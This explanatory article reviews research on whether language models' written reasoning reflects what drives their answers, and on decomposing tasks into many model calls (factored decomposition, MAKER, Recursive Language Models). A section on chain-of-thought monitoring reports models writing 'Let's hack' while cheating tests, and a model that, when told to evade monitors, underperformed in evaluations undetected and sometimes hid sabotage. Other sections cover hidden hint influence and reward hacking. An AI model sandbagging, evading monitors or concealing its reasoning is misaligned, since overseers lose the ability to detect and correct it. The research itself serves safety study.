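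With *factored decomposition*, the model first writes only the subquestions. The program sends each one in a new prompt, without the original question or the other subquestions. Some subquestions depend on earlier answers. For example, the model can't write one about Great Danes until an earlier answer has identified the breed. When the model signals that it has enough information, the program sends a final prompt with the original question and all the subquestions and their answers.

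For this question, chain of thought takes two model calls. Factored decomposition takes about seven: one to list the subquestions, three to answer them, two to update and close the list, and one to choose the answer.

The model was an RLHF-trained relative of Claude 1.3. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets. Two sets required combining several facts, one covered elementary science, and one contained questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

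### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

If a model relies on its written reasoning, removing part of it should often change the answer. The program therefore requested an answer after showing the model none of its steps, then the first, then the first two, and so on. The score is roughly the average share of answers that differed from the one given with all the steps. Suppose 40% differ with no reasoning, 20% with half of it and none with all of it. The average is 20%. A score near zero would mean that the model gives nearly the same answers without the reasoning as with it.

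In another test, the researchers had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite the later steps to follow from it. They then replaced the original reasoning with this version and counted how often the final answer changed. In a factored example about whether spiders can help eggplant farmers, changing a subanswer to say that spiders don't eat pests changed the final answer from yes to no. In a chain-of-thought example, they inserted a claim that seeing a full moon turns people into werewolves, but the later steps were accurate again and the model still answered that nothing in particular happens.

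The researchers judged that over two-thirds of the altered samples contained mistakes that should almost certainly have changed the answer. With chain of thought, only 9.6% of answers changed. If at least two-thirds of the chain-of-thought samples contained such mistakes, the model changed its answer in response to them at most about 14% of the time.

### Keeping a hint away from a subquestion

The third kind of test adds a hint that should not affect the answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer but added that they were curious what the model thought. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell and checked samples of the reasoning to confirm that the model didn't mention the hint.

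Suppose the user suggests that Scooby-Doo would fit. With chain of thought, this suggestion is in the model's context while it estimates the size of the pouch. It might write that pouches stretch a long way and that Scooby often squeezes into small spaces, then answer yes. A reader would see a weak argument about pouches, with no sign that the user's suggestion prompted it.

With factored decomposition, the prompt for that step contains only general instructions, examples and the question of how big an average kangaroo pouch is. As long as the subquestion stays the same, the prompt is identical with and without the hint, so the hint can't affect the answer. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' example, the pouch is about 12 inches deep and an average male Great Dane stands at least 32 inches tall. The model could still give in to the user when it picks the final answer, but that answer would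 contradict the recorded measurements.

The table shows results for all three methods. Higher numbers in the second and third rows mean the model relied more on its written reasoning.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
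| Change in accuracy when the examples all have answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

Almost all of the protection appeared in the test with the user's suggestion. Differences in the test with answer A were small, and the researchers attributed the 2.1-point gain to noise.

Isolation fails if the hint influences the subquestions. A model biased towards agreeing with the user might ask how far a pouch can stretch and how small Scooby-Doo was as a puppy. Even if each isolated call answered honestly, the answers together would still favour yes. A reader could see that the questions were odd but couldn't tell that the hint had caused them.

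An experiment in *MoE-Context* (2026) shows how such a leak can happen. A model retried 30 problems after a wrong attempt. With the old attempt in view, it copied the wrong value 26 times. When the program hid the attempt, the model copied the value 5 times, and each time the value was in a note it had written about the attempt. When the program hid the notes too, the copying stopped.

The wording of a subquestion can also carry an assumption. For example, "How does a kangaroo carry a large dog?" presupposes that a kangaroo can carry one. In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) found that even strong models were susceptible to presuppositions when checking claims. Splitting the claims into questions without presuppositions improved results by up to 2–5%.

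### The price of isolation

Radhakrishnan and colleagues plot accuracy against a single faithfulness score, the average of the three measures after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Across the three methods, accuracy falls as faithfulness rises. Chain-of-thought decomposition scores only 0.4 points lower than chain of thought, a difference of about five of the 1,200 questions, which could easily be chance. Factored decomposition scores 4.2 points lower, or about 50 questions, but still does better than the 79.7% the model scored when it answered directly after seeing the worked examples.

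Some of the lost accuracy comes from missing context. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without seeing the original question, then repeated them without fixing them. The researchers thought training a model to decompose questions might reduce the loss.

How much accuracy decomposition loses also depends on the prompt. When the user suggested a wrong answer, factored decomposition, the most faithful method, was also the most accurate, at about 73%, compared with about 65% for chain of thought and 57% for chain-of-thought decomposition. These figures come from subtracting the losses in the last row of the table from the accuracies in the first.

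Factored decomposition had the best result on every faithfulness measure. The other two methods are harder to rank because chain-of-thought decomposition made the model respond much more to inserted mistakes but also made it more susceptible to the user's suggestion.

Another possible reason for factored decomposition's high scores is its final prompt, which told the model that the subanswers had been carefully selected for accuracy and that it should defer to them on all matters. The other two methods had no such instruction, so it can't explain why inserted mistakes changed 28.7% of answers with chain-of-thought decomposition and only 9.6% with chain of thought. But it could explain the smaller rise to 33.6% with factored decomposition, and much of the difference in the cutting test. The model would still be relying on the subanswers, but because of the instruction rather than because the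 subquestions were answered in isolation.

### What a high score can hide

One of the worked examples in the factored prompt asks whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and its only subquestion is the same question. This example would do very well in the mistake test, because changing the subanswer to "no" should also change the final answer, even though the record would contain no reasoning, just the same answer twice.

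The same problem applies on a smaller scale to every subanswer. The tests measure how much the final answer depends on the written subanswers, but not how the model produced them. The model might remember the depth of a kangaroo's pouch, work it out from the size of a joey or make it up, and all three could produce the same sentence. The researchers acknowledge that they could not access the model's real reasoning to compare it with the text.

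Isolated answers can also combine badly. One question was when you should watch out for vampires, and the correct answer was that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. The model's first subquestion was whether vampires exist "according to common folklore and mythology", and the answer was no. Later subquestions also referred to folklore, and the last subanswer was that you should watch out during a new moon. The model's final choice was "in dark places". A reader can see where the folklore came in, but not why the model went from a new moon to dark places.

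Another test shows that a better score doesn't always mean more faithful reasoning. Users gave an opinion while introducing themselves, then asked a related question. A model that never favoured their views would have disagreed with them about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain of thought. The researchers didn't count this as a gain in faithfulness, because the model openly discussed the user's views in its reasoning. Factored decomposition probably scored higher because its subquestions left out information about the user.

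The mistake test is also ambiguous, because it counts a model as ignoring its reasoning even when the model notices the inserted mistake, corrects it and keeps its answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, try to separate these cases, but how often a model was judged to ignore a mistake rather than correct it depended heavily on the instructions they gave to the model that judged the replies. The share of answers that followed the mistake was much more reliable.

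How often a mistake led to a wrong answer depended mainly on how hard the task was. Jia and Mu changed one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, mistakes led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time on grade-school maths, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of mistake differed between tasks, so they also inserted numerical mistakes into harder arithmetic, where 64.5% led to wrong answers.

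These results help explain the low scores for chain of thought in 2023. The Anthropic model got 79.7% of questions right without any written reasoning, so it usually didn't need the steps. The results also suggest that in factored cognition, the reasoning a model writes within a call may matter less to its answer, because splitting a question makes each part easier. The subanswers matter more, because later calls depend on them.

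### Do newer models state what influenced them?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the decomposition experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so it seems to be unknown whether isolation still makes reasoning more faithful in current models, or how much it lowers their accuracy. The closest recent work, *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), reports that splitting questions improves accuracy less in frontier models than in weaker ones. It also finds that disagreement between answers from different prompting methods is a good sign of an error, but this tests reliability rather than faithfulness.

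There is much more evidence about reasoning models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice prompts and checked whether the models described how the cues influenced them. Three reasoning models described this influence much more reliably than all the non-reasoning models tested, including GPT-4o.

How much a reader learns about a model's reasoning depends on which text they can see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer.

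| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning before the answer | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who reads only the answer would miss the hint in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who also reads the reasoning. In an extreme case from *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. These figures may overstate how much the models reveal, because Young counted keywords related to the hint, and a model can mention a professor's opinion without identifying it as the reason for its answer.

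They may also understate it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never names the hint. In one example, the hint leads a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. The text doesn't mention the hint, but it does include the bad argument that connects the hint to the answer, so readers can criticise that argument. This defence is weaker if a hint acts through many small choices of wording. *Thought Branches* (2025) treats that as a real possibility and proposes having the model continue its reasoning many times from different points to find where the answer starts to shift.

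Sometimes a model reasons correctly but gives an answer that doesn't match its reasoning. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports that small models trained on questions where an option's position was a clue to the right answer could work out the right number and still pick the wrong option. The rates were roughly 29% and 19% in the two worst-affected models. A planner that reads only the chosen letter would pass this error on, but it would avoid the error if it read the number from the reasoning instead.

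It is also unclear whether more training will help. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that alters a model's reasoning and measures the effect, finds that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, and that accurate models aren't necessarily faithful. This doesn't contradict Chua and Evans, who measured whether models describe a cue, because a model could describe the cue and still give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning.

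### Reading the reasoning for signs of trouble

For safety, the text may not need to give a complete account of the model's reasoning, as long as it reveals dangerous plans. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes this case. The position paper, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, proposes automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious behaviour. Models caught cheating in tests have often written things like "Let's hack".

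Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might show how it reached its answer. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, though this tendency could disappear. Hard tasks also require them to do so. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. Results from a late layer can only get back to an early one if the model writes them down as text, so a long chain of dependent steps has to go through the chain of thought.

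Even if this argument is right, people may not be able to understand the text, and the incriminating part may not be in it. Korbak and colleagues also point out that faithfulness tests usually rely on simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write. The Anthropic experiment has this weakness too.

The paper calls the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning fragile. Heavier reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable language, and training the chain of thought to look good could teach models to leave things out. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

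OpenAI published monitorability results for GPT-6 Astra, and they were worse than those for its previous model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models.

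OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, which it says suggests that evasion may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the argument that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

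Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which can send information through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less concerned about this having made Astra harder to monitor than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

Factored decomposition keeps a partial record of the reasoning even if the model's architecture changes, because the program passes subquestions and subanswers between calls as text. But a more capable model can do more within each call, including chains of steps that an earlier model would have had to write down. To keep the record equally informative, a designer would have to split tasks into smaller pieces as models improve, even when the model no longer needs the help.

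## Decomposition at scale: a million-step task and recursive models

Splitting the Scooby-Doo question took about seven model calls. In late 2025, two groups published systems that can make thousands or millions of calls for a single task. One system splits the task according to a program fixed before the run begins, while the other lets the model decide how to split it by writing the program as it works.

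### One call for every move

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, which is 3 moves for two disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

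Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle without a single wrong move. Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate model call. The prompt contains the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and a strategy in two parts:

1. If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
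2. If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

With two disks, the small one moves to the second peg, the large one moves to the third, and then the small one moves on top of the large one. The same strategy works for any even number of disks.

The model replies with its move and the new position of every disk. The program copies both into the next prompt and leaves out the model's reasoning, so the prompts don't get longer as the run goes on.

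MAKER takes a vote on every move because breaking the task into small steps isn't enough on its own. If each reply is right 99% of the time, the chance of 1,048,575 right replies in a row is about 1 in 10^4577.

### Why a small lead is enough

The program sends the same prompt repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all the wrong replies agree. What is the chance that the right answer wins?

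Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every vote for its opposite. The result is a series in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. Dividing the first by the second gives (p / (1 − p))^k, whatever *w* is. Every winning series has a mirror image of this kind, so the right answer is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of them must win eventually, which gives

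```
P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

To solve the puzzle, the right answer has to win all 1,048,575 votes. The table shows what happens when *p* is 0.99.

| Lead required (*k*) | Wrong decisions | Chance that every move is right | Expected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.2 million |
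| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |

Going from *k* = 3 to *k* = 4 takes a third more replies and turns likely failure into near-certain success. Each extra vote in the required lead makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, and the total number of replies grows in proportion to *s* × ln *s*.

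Meyerson and colleagues also calculate the cost of making several moves per call. Two replies then count as the same answer only if all their moves match, which is rare for long series. For *m* moves per call, the cost is proportional to 1 / p^(m−1). If *p* is 0.99 and *k* stays the same, making 100 moves per call would cost 2.7 times as much as making one, and making 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much.

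### When the errors aren't independent

The formula assumes that replies are independent and that *p* is the same for every move. If the model gives the same wrong answer at a particular position 60% of the time, voting with *k* = 3 raises the error rate there to 77%. One such position among a million would probably make the whole run fail.

In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move was wrong in both runs. If errors were independent, they expected the full run to have at most one or two moves on which the first two replies were both wrong. But they found many more when they counted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

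Move 10,241 was the most difficult and took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, so the last disk on the third peg's list, disk 2, was free to move. In sample replies for the two leading wrong answers, the model read that list from the wrong end and put disk 13 on the peg, as if disk 14 were on top. Both answers had the same move but recorded the new position differently, so the program counted their votes separately.

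MAKER reduces shared errors by discarding any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About 1 in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 replies of more than about 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model treated a disk underneath another as free to move, found three candidates for the "only legal move", and went in circles until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Such replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them mattered because they tended to occur on the same moves.

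The format check confirms that each of the 20 disks appears exactly once, but not that the move is legal. A few lines of code could have rejected moving disk 13 onto disk 2 without any votes. Voting is more useful where nobody can write such a check, but in those tasks two good answers may not match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and rewording the prompt between votes so that one confusing phrasing can't affect every vote.

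### Choosing a model for three million calls

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on a sample of moves. The rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew. The method depends on this because its calculation uses one error rate for the whole task.

The best model for this job is the one with the lowest cost per right answer. Among the proprietary models, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason at length before replying, had by far the lowest expected cost. The researchers estimate that it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been even cheaper, but they found its hosting service less reliable.

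They aimed for a 95% chance of success and calculated that *k* = 3 would be enough. According to the formula, this holds only if at most about one reply in 270 is wrong. The run got every move right. It used at least three replies per move, or over 3.1 million calls in total, and later votes added almost nothing to the cost.

This is one successful run on one puzzle, but a million correct decisions in a row would be extremely unlikely without the voting. The run also shows that a weak model in a good outer program can make more correct decisions in a row than a much stronger model used alone, at least on a task this regular.

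### What the prompt gave away

One obvious objection is that people had already done the hard part. The two rules in the prompt are a complete algorithm for the puzzle, and a short Python program that follows them would print all the moves in seconds without calling a model. Someone also had to know that the task splits into single moves, and that each call needs only the current position and the previous move.

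Meyerson and colleagues grant that code could solve the puzzle, but say their aim was to test *execution*, which is carrying out a strategy, separately from *insight*, which is finding one. They therefore gave the model a strategy, as earlier studies had done. They add that this is the strategy language models suggest most often when they aren't given one.

This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of execution. It doesn't address John Wentworth's objection that many problems don't split in any obvious way, and Meyerson and colleagues say it isn't yet known which important problems are impossible or impractical to split.

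They did try a version in which the model decides how to split the problem, and tested it on multiplication. The model writes several ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and recombine the answers, and further calls to the model vote for the best. The program repeats this on each part, then has the model solve the smallest parts and vote on the results. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini got every multiplication of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of those with six digits, better than it did with a single call.

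A pocket calculator can do this multiplication, but with five levels of splits and *k* = 3, the program could need 470 calls to write the candidates, before any voting. Schools also teach ways to split up a multiplication, so the model had probably seen many examples. The test is some evidence that voting can also help with choosing a split, but not that a model can find one for an unfamiliar problem.

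### A model that writes its own outer program

Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues' *THREAD* (2024) had already let the model decide when to split a task. The model writes a line describing a subtask, followed by a marker. The program then pauses generation, has the model carry out the subtask in a new context, and inserts only the result. The model can split subtasks further in the same way. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, GPT-3.5 succeeded 95.5% of the time with this method, compared with 82.1% for the best alternative without a memory of earlier attempts.

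In THREAD, the model has to write out each subtask, so starting thousands of them is impractical. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) removes this limit by letting the model start subtasks from code. The system is designed for very long inputs. GPT-5, the paper's main model, can take in at most 272,000 tokens, and its answers get worse well before that, particularly if the question depends on many parts of the text.

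A Recursive Language Model (RLM) stores the input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting all of it into a prompt. It gives a language model only the question and basic facts about the input, such as its length. The model writes code, and the RLM runs it and returns the beginning of the printed output to the model. The code can also call a language model on any piece of the input. These steps repeat until the model returns an answer.

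One of the example tasks in the system prompt asks how many jobs a man had, given that he became famous for his book *The Great Gatsby*. Suppose the documents contain a million characters. A run could go like this:

1. The model prints the first few thousand characters to see what kind of text it has.
2. It writes code that cuts the text into ten pieces and asks the question about each.
3. It uses one more call to combine the ten answers.
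4. It returns the result.

The code for the second and third steps is short:

```
answers = []
for start in range(0, len(context), 100_000):
    piece = context[start : start + 100_000]
    answers.append(llm_query(question + "\n" + piece))

final_answer = llm_query(question + "\n" + "\n".join(answers))
```

This takes 11 calls from within the code, plus a few for the main model that writes it. If the text were a hundred times longer, the same loop would make 1,000 calls for the pieces without the main model having to write more code. If the answers no longer fitted into one prompt, the main model would have to combine them in stages.

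The split also creates problems that a single reader wouldn't have. If one piece describes F. Scott Fitzgerald's work in advertising but never mentions *The Great Gatsby*, the call that processes it has to identify him as the book's author without help from the text. Two pieces may describe the same job in different words, and the last call has to match them. Isolated subquestions in factored decomposition had the same problems, except that here no person chose the split.

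### What storing the text and splitting it each contribute

Zhang and colleagues used four main benchmarks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large collections of code. BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from a few documents in a set of 1,000 totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every line of a text and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all pairs of users who meet certain conditions, so the work grows with the square of the text's length.

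They compared RLMs with GPT-5 alone and with several existing methods. A compaction agent summarises the text whenever the prompt gets full. CodeAct can run code and call another model but receives the whole input in its prompt. The coding agents OpenCode and Claude Code did much better when the researchers put the input in a file. The table shows scores out of 100. All the methods use GPT-5 as their main model, except Claude Code, which uses Claude Opus 4.1.

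| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with model calls | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code with a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |
| RLM without calls from code | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
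| RLM with up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit into its prompt, so comparing RLMs with it doesn't show whether splitting the task helps. Most of the gain came from storing the text outside the prompt. An RLM that couldn't call another model still scored 88.0, and OpenCode scored higher than every RLM when it was given the text in a file.

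Splitting helped when the answer depended on most of the text. On OOLONG, an RLM without calls had to rely on rules such as keyword search, and one level of calls raised its score from 36.0 to 56.0. The largest gains were on OOLONG-Pairs, but Zhang and colleagues created that benchmark themselves, and it has only 20 questions.

Allowing more splitting didn't always help. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the score on CodeQA fell from 66.0 without calls to 44.0 with up to three levels of calls. The model often wrote code with syntax errors, and when it called other RLMs to handle the pieces, they made the same kind of errors.

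### The typical cost and the average cost

MAKER's designers could estimate the cost of a run before starting it, but the cost of an RLM run depends on the program the model writes. Zhang and colleagues found that the median RLM run cost less than the median base-model run, but the average was higher because in a few runs the model had difficulty finding an answer and kept making calls.

On OOLONG, GPT-5 alone cost $0.14 per question on average, with a standard deviation of $0.02. An RLM with one level of calls cost $0.43, with a standard deviation of $0.85. Nine runs at $0.13 and one at $3.13 would give roughly the same average and spread. With up to two levels, the average rose to $1.10 and the standard deviation to $3.25, but the score hardly changed.

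The RLM's cost compares more favourably with that of other methods. On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM averaged $0.99, against $2.03 for Claude Code with a file. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having the smaller GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would cost $1.50 to $2.75. An RLM can cost less because its code can skip documents that look irrelevant.

The number of calls also depends on the model. With the prompt Zhang and colleagues had written for GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks. The researchers had to add a warning that calls are expensive and advice to group 1,000 lines into 200 calls instead of making one call per line. They leave the risk of runaway costs to future work. A developer could limit the number of calls, but some runs would then end without an answer.

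### How much help the model needs with the split

A test on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems with parts that depend on each other, compared letting GPT-5.2 choose how to split each problem with giving it a procedure written by people. The procedure, given as detailed hints in some runs, was to list the subproblems and what each one depends on, solve those that were ready, check every answer before using it, and copy the checked answers into later prompts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

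| Setup | All | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, similar hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM did far better than GPT-5.2 alone on logic and chess but much worse on maths and computer science. With hints, the RLM beat GPT-5.2 alone on every subject. Similar hints lowered GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 28.6 when it had to follow them in a single reply. It improved only on maths, where it beat even the RLM with hints.

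So the model can carry out a complicated split, but it doesn't reliably choose a good one. The main system prompt also contains worked examples, and Zhang and colleagues found that these improved both the first split and the final score on OOLONG, even when an example was unrelated to the task. The model often recovered from a bad first split, but runs that began with a good one did better. The people who wrote the examples had therefore already made part of the choice of split.

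In one of the checks from the hints, the model asks for an answer again in different words and accepts it only if both replies agree. This is a small version of MAKER's vote, with a lead of two, and the rewording is meant to make shared mistakes less likely.

### Does isolation help a model learn?

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026) studies whether models that solve each subproblem in isolation do better on problems unlike those in their training. Yang, Li and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers from scratch on arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result, which is a much simpler setup than a language model that writes Python.

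In `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model learned from the full record of such calculations, as in chain of thought. The other learned from the same calculations but saw only the current subproblem and the results returned to it, so when it squared 4, it didn't see the rest of the expression.

The recursive model needed fewer examples to do well on new expressions of the same kind, but with enough data both models were nearly perfect. Their performance differed when Yang and colleagues trained them on calculations of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

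| Length compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible digits, 10% is about what guessing would achieve. The recursive model lost accuracy mainly on the longest calculations, where some subproblems were also longer than any it was trained on.

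Yang and colleagues suspected that the model with the full record had learned shortcuts, so they tested both models on training data with shortcuts deliberately added. In one training set, an intermediate value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. Both models got 100% on similar problems. When the two values no longer matched, the model with the full record got 7.0% right and copied the intermediate value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that value, got 87.3% right. Results were similar for five other shortcuts.

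Their mathematical argument explains why. A model that sees the full record can learn to ignore everything outside the current subproblem, but training tends to favour the simplest rule that fits the data, and copying that value may be simpler than doing the arithmetic. They prove that if the learned rule is simpler than every rule that fits the data using only the subproblem, the model must get at least one training subproblem wrong when it appears alone. A model that sees only the subproblem gives the same answer wherever it appears because the rest of the record can't affect it, just as a user's hint couldn't affect the isolated question about the kangaroo's pouch.

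This supports isolation as a way to reuse familiar steps in longer problems. The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of subproblem. The training data also showed where to split each expression, so this provides little evidence about whether a model will choose good splits, which was the weak point on LongCoT-mini.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence on that question. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples from a larger model's RLM runs. Its scores on the four main benchmarks rose by a median of 28%, although the training tasks were unrelated to them. In another experiment, a smaller model trained to find two passages in texts of up to 64,000 tokens also improved at finding eight passages in texts of up to a million. Both results suggest that models can learn general habits for splitting problems, such as looking at the input first and working on short pieces, but neither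 experiment involved problems that are hard to split.

### Reading the program before or after it runs

MAKER's outer program is a loop over the moves with a smaller loop for the votes, and anyone can read it before it runs and know what every prompt will contain. The three million replies are too many to read, but a few lines of code can check every chosen move against the rules of the puzzle. The vote counts also show which moves to inspect, since most took three votes and move 10,241 took 18. The counts reveal an error only if it causes disagreement, because a mistake that every reply shares would look like a unanimous decision.

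In an RLM, the model writes its program during the run and may write a different one for the next question, so carefully reviewing one run tells the reader little about the next. But the code does show in detail how the model handled the text. If it searches a set of trial reports for "placebo" and skips the rest, the reader can see that it would miss a report that mentions only a "dummy pill". A chain of thought doesn't reveal which passages the model ignored.

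The code determines what happens, regardless of its comments, as with the search functions that GPT-4 wrote. In the *Great Gatsby* example, a comment in the researchers' prompt gives the number of pieces as five, but the code below it makes ten.

The systems also differ in how much the model controls. In MAKER, a reply can affect later calls only through the move and the disk positions it reports. Meyerson and colleagues argue that such narrow tasks make models easier to audit and give them less opportunity to cooperate in causing harm, though they didn't test this. In an RLM, the fixed part is a loop that runs whatever the model writes, which makes King's preference for an outer program almost meaningless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best ways to put guardrails on RLMs are largely unexplored.

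The hints for LongCoT-mini suggest a compromise. They have the model list the subproblems and their dependencies as a plan before solving any of them. A program could pause there to check that every dependency exists and that none of them form a loop, and a person could correct the plan before paying for the remaining calls.

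## Frontier models that plan with no outer program

A Recursive Language Model needs an outer program only to run the code that the model writes. A simpler design has no outer program: the model receives the whole task in one prompt and returns a plan. This would have worked badly in 2023, when GPT-4 solved about a third of small block puzzles at the first attempt. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests how well it works now. A later version, renamed *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, adds newer models and more planners.

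### One attempt at each of 360 tasks

The study uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Because the domains are public, the researchers generated 45 new tasks for each, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The new tasks cover the same range of sizes as those in the competition.

Each prompt contained the PDDL domain and task files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had no tools, so they couldn't write a search program and run it. They got one attempt per task. VAL checked each plan, but the models received no feedback. The classical planners had up to 30 minutes.

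Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and the best planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, DeepSeek-R1 157, and GPT-3.5 none.

### Ahead in two domains, behind in others

Results vary widely between domains, which the totals don't show. The table compares two 2025 models with LAMA, a widely used planner that the researchers stopped after it found its first plan. In the columns marked "disguised", random strings replaced all the names in the files.

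| Domain | Largest task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (block puzzles) | 477 blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
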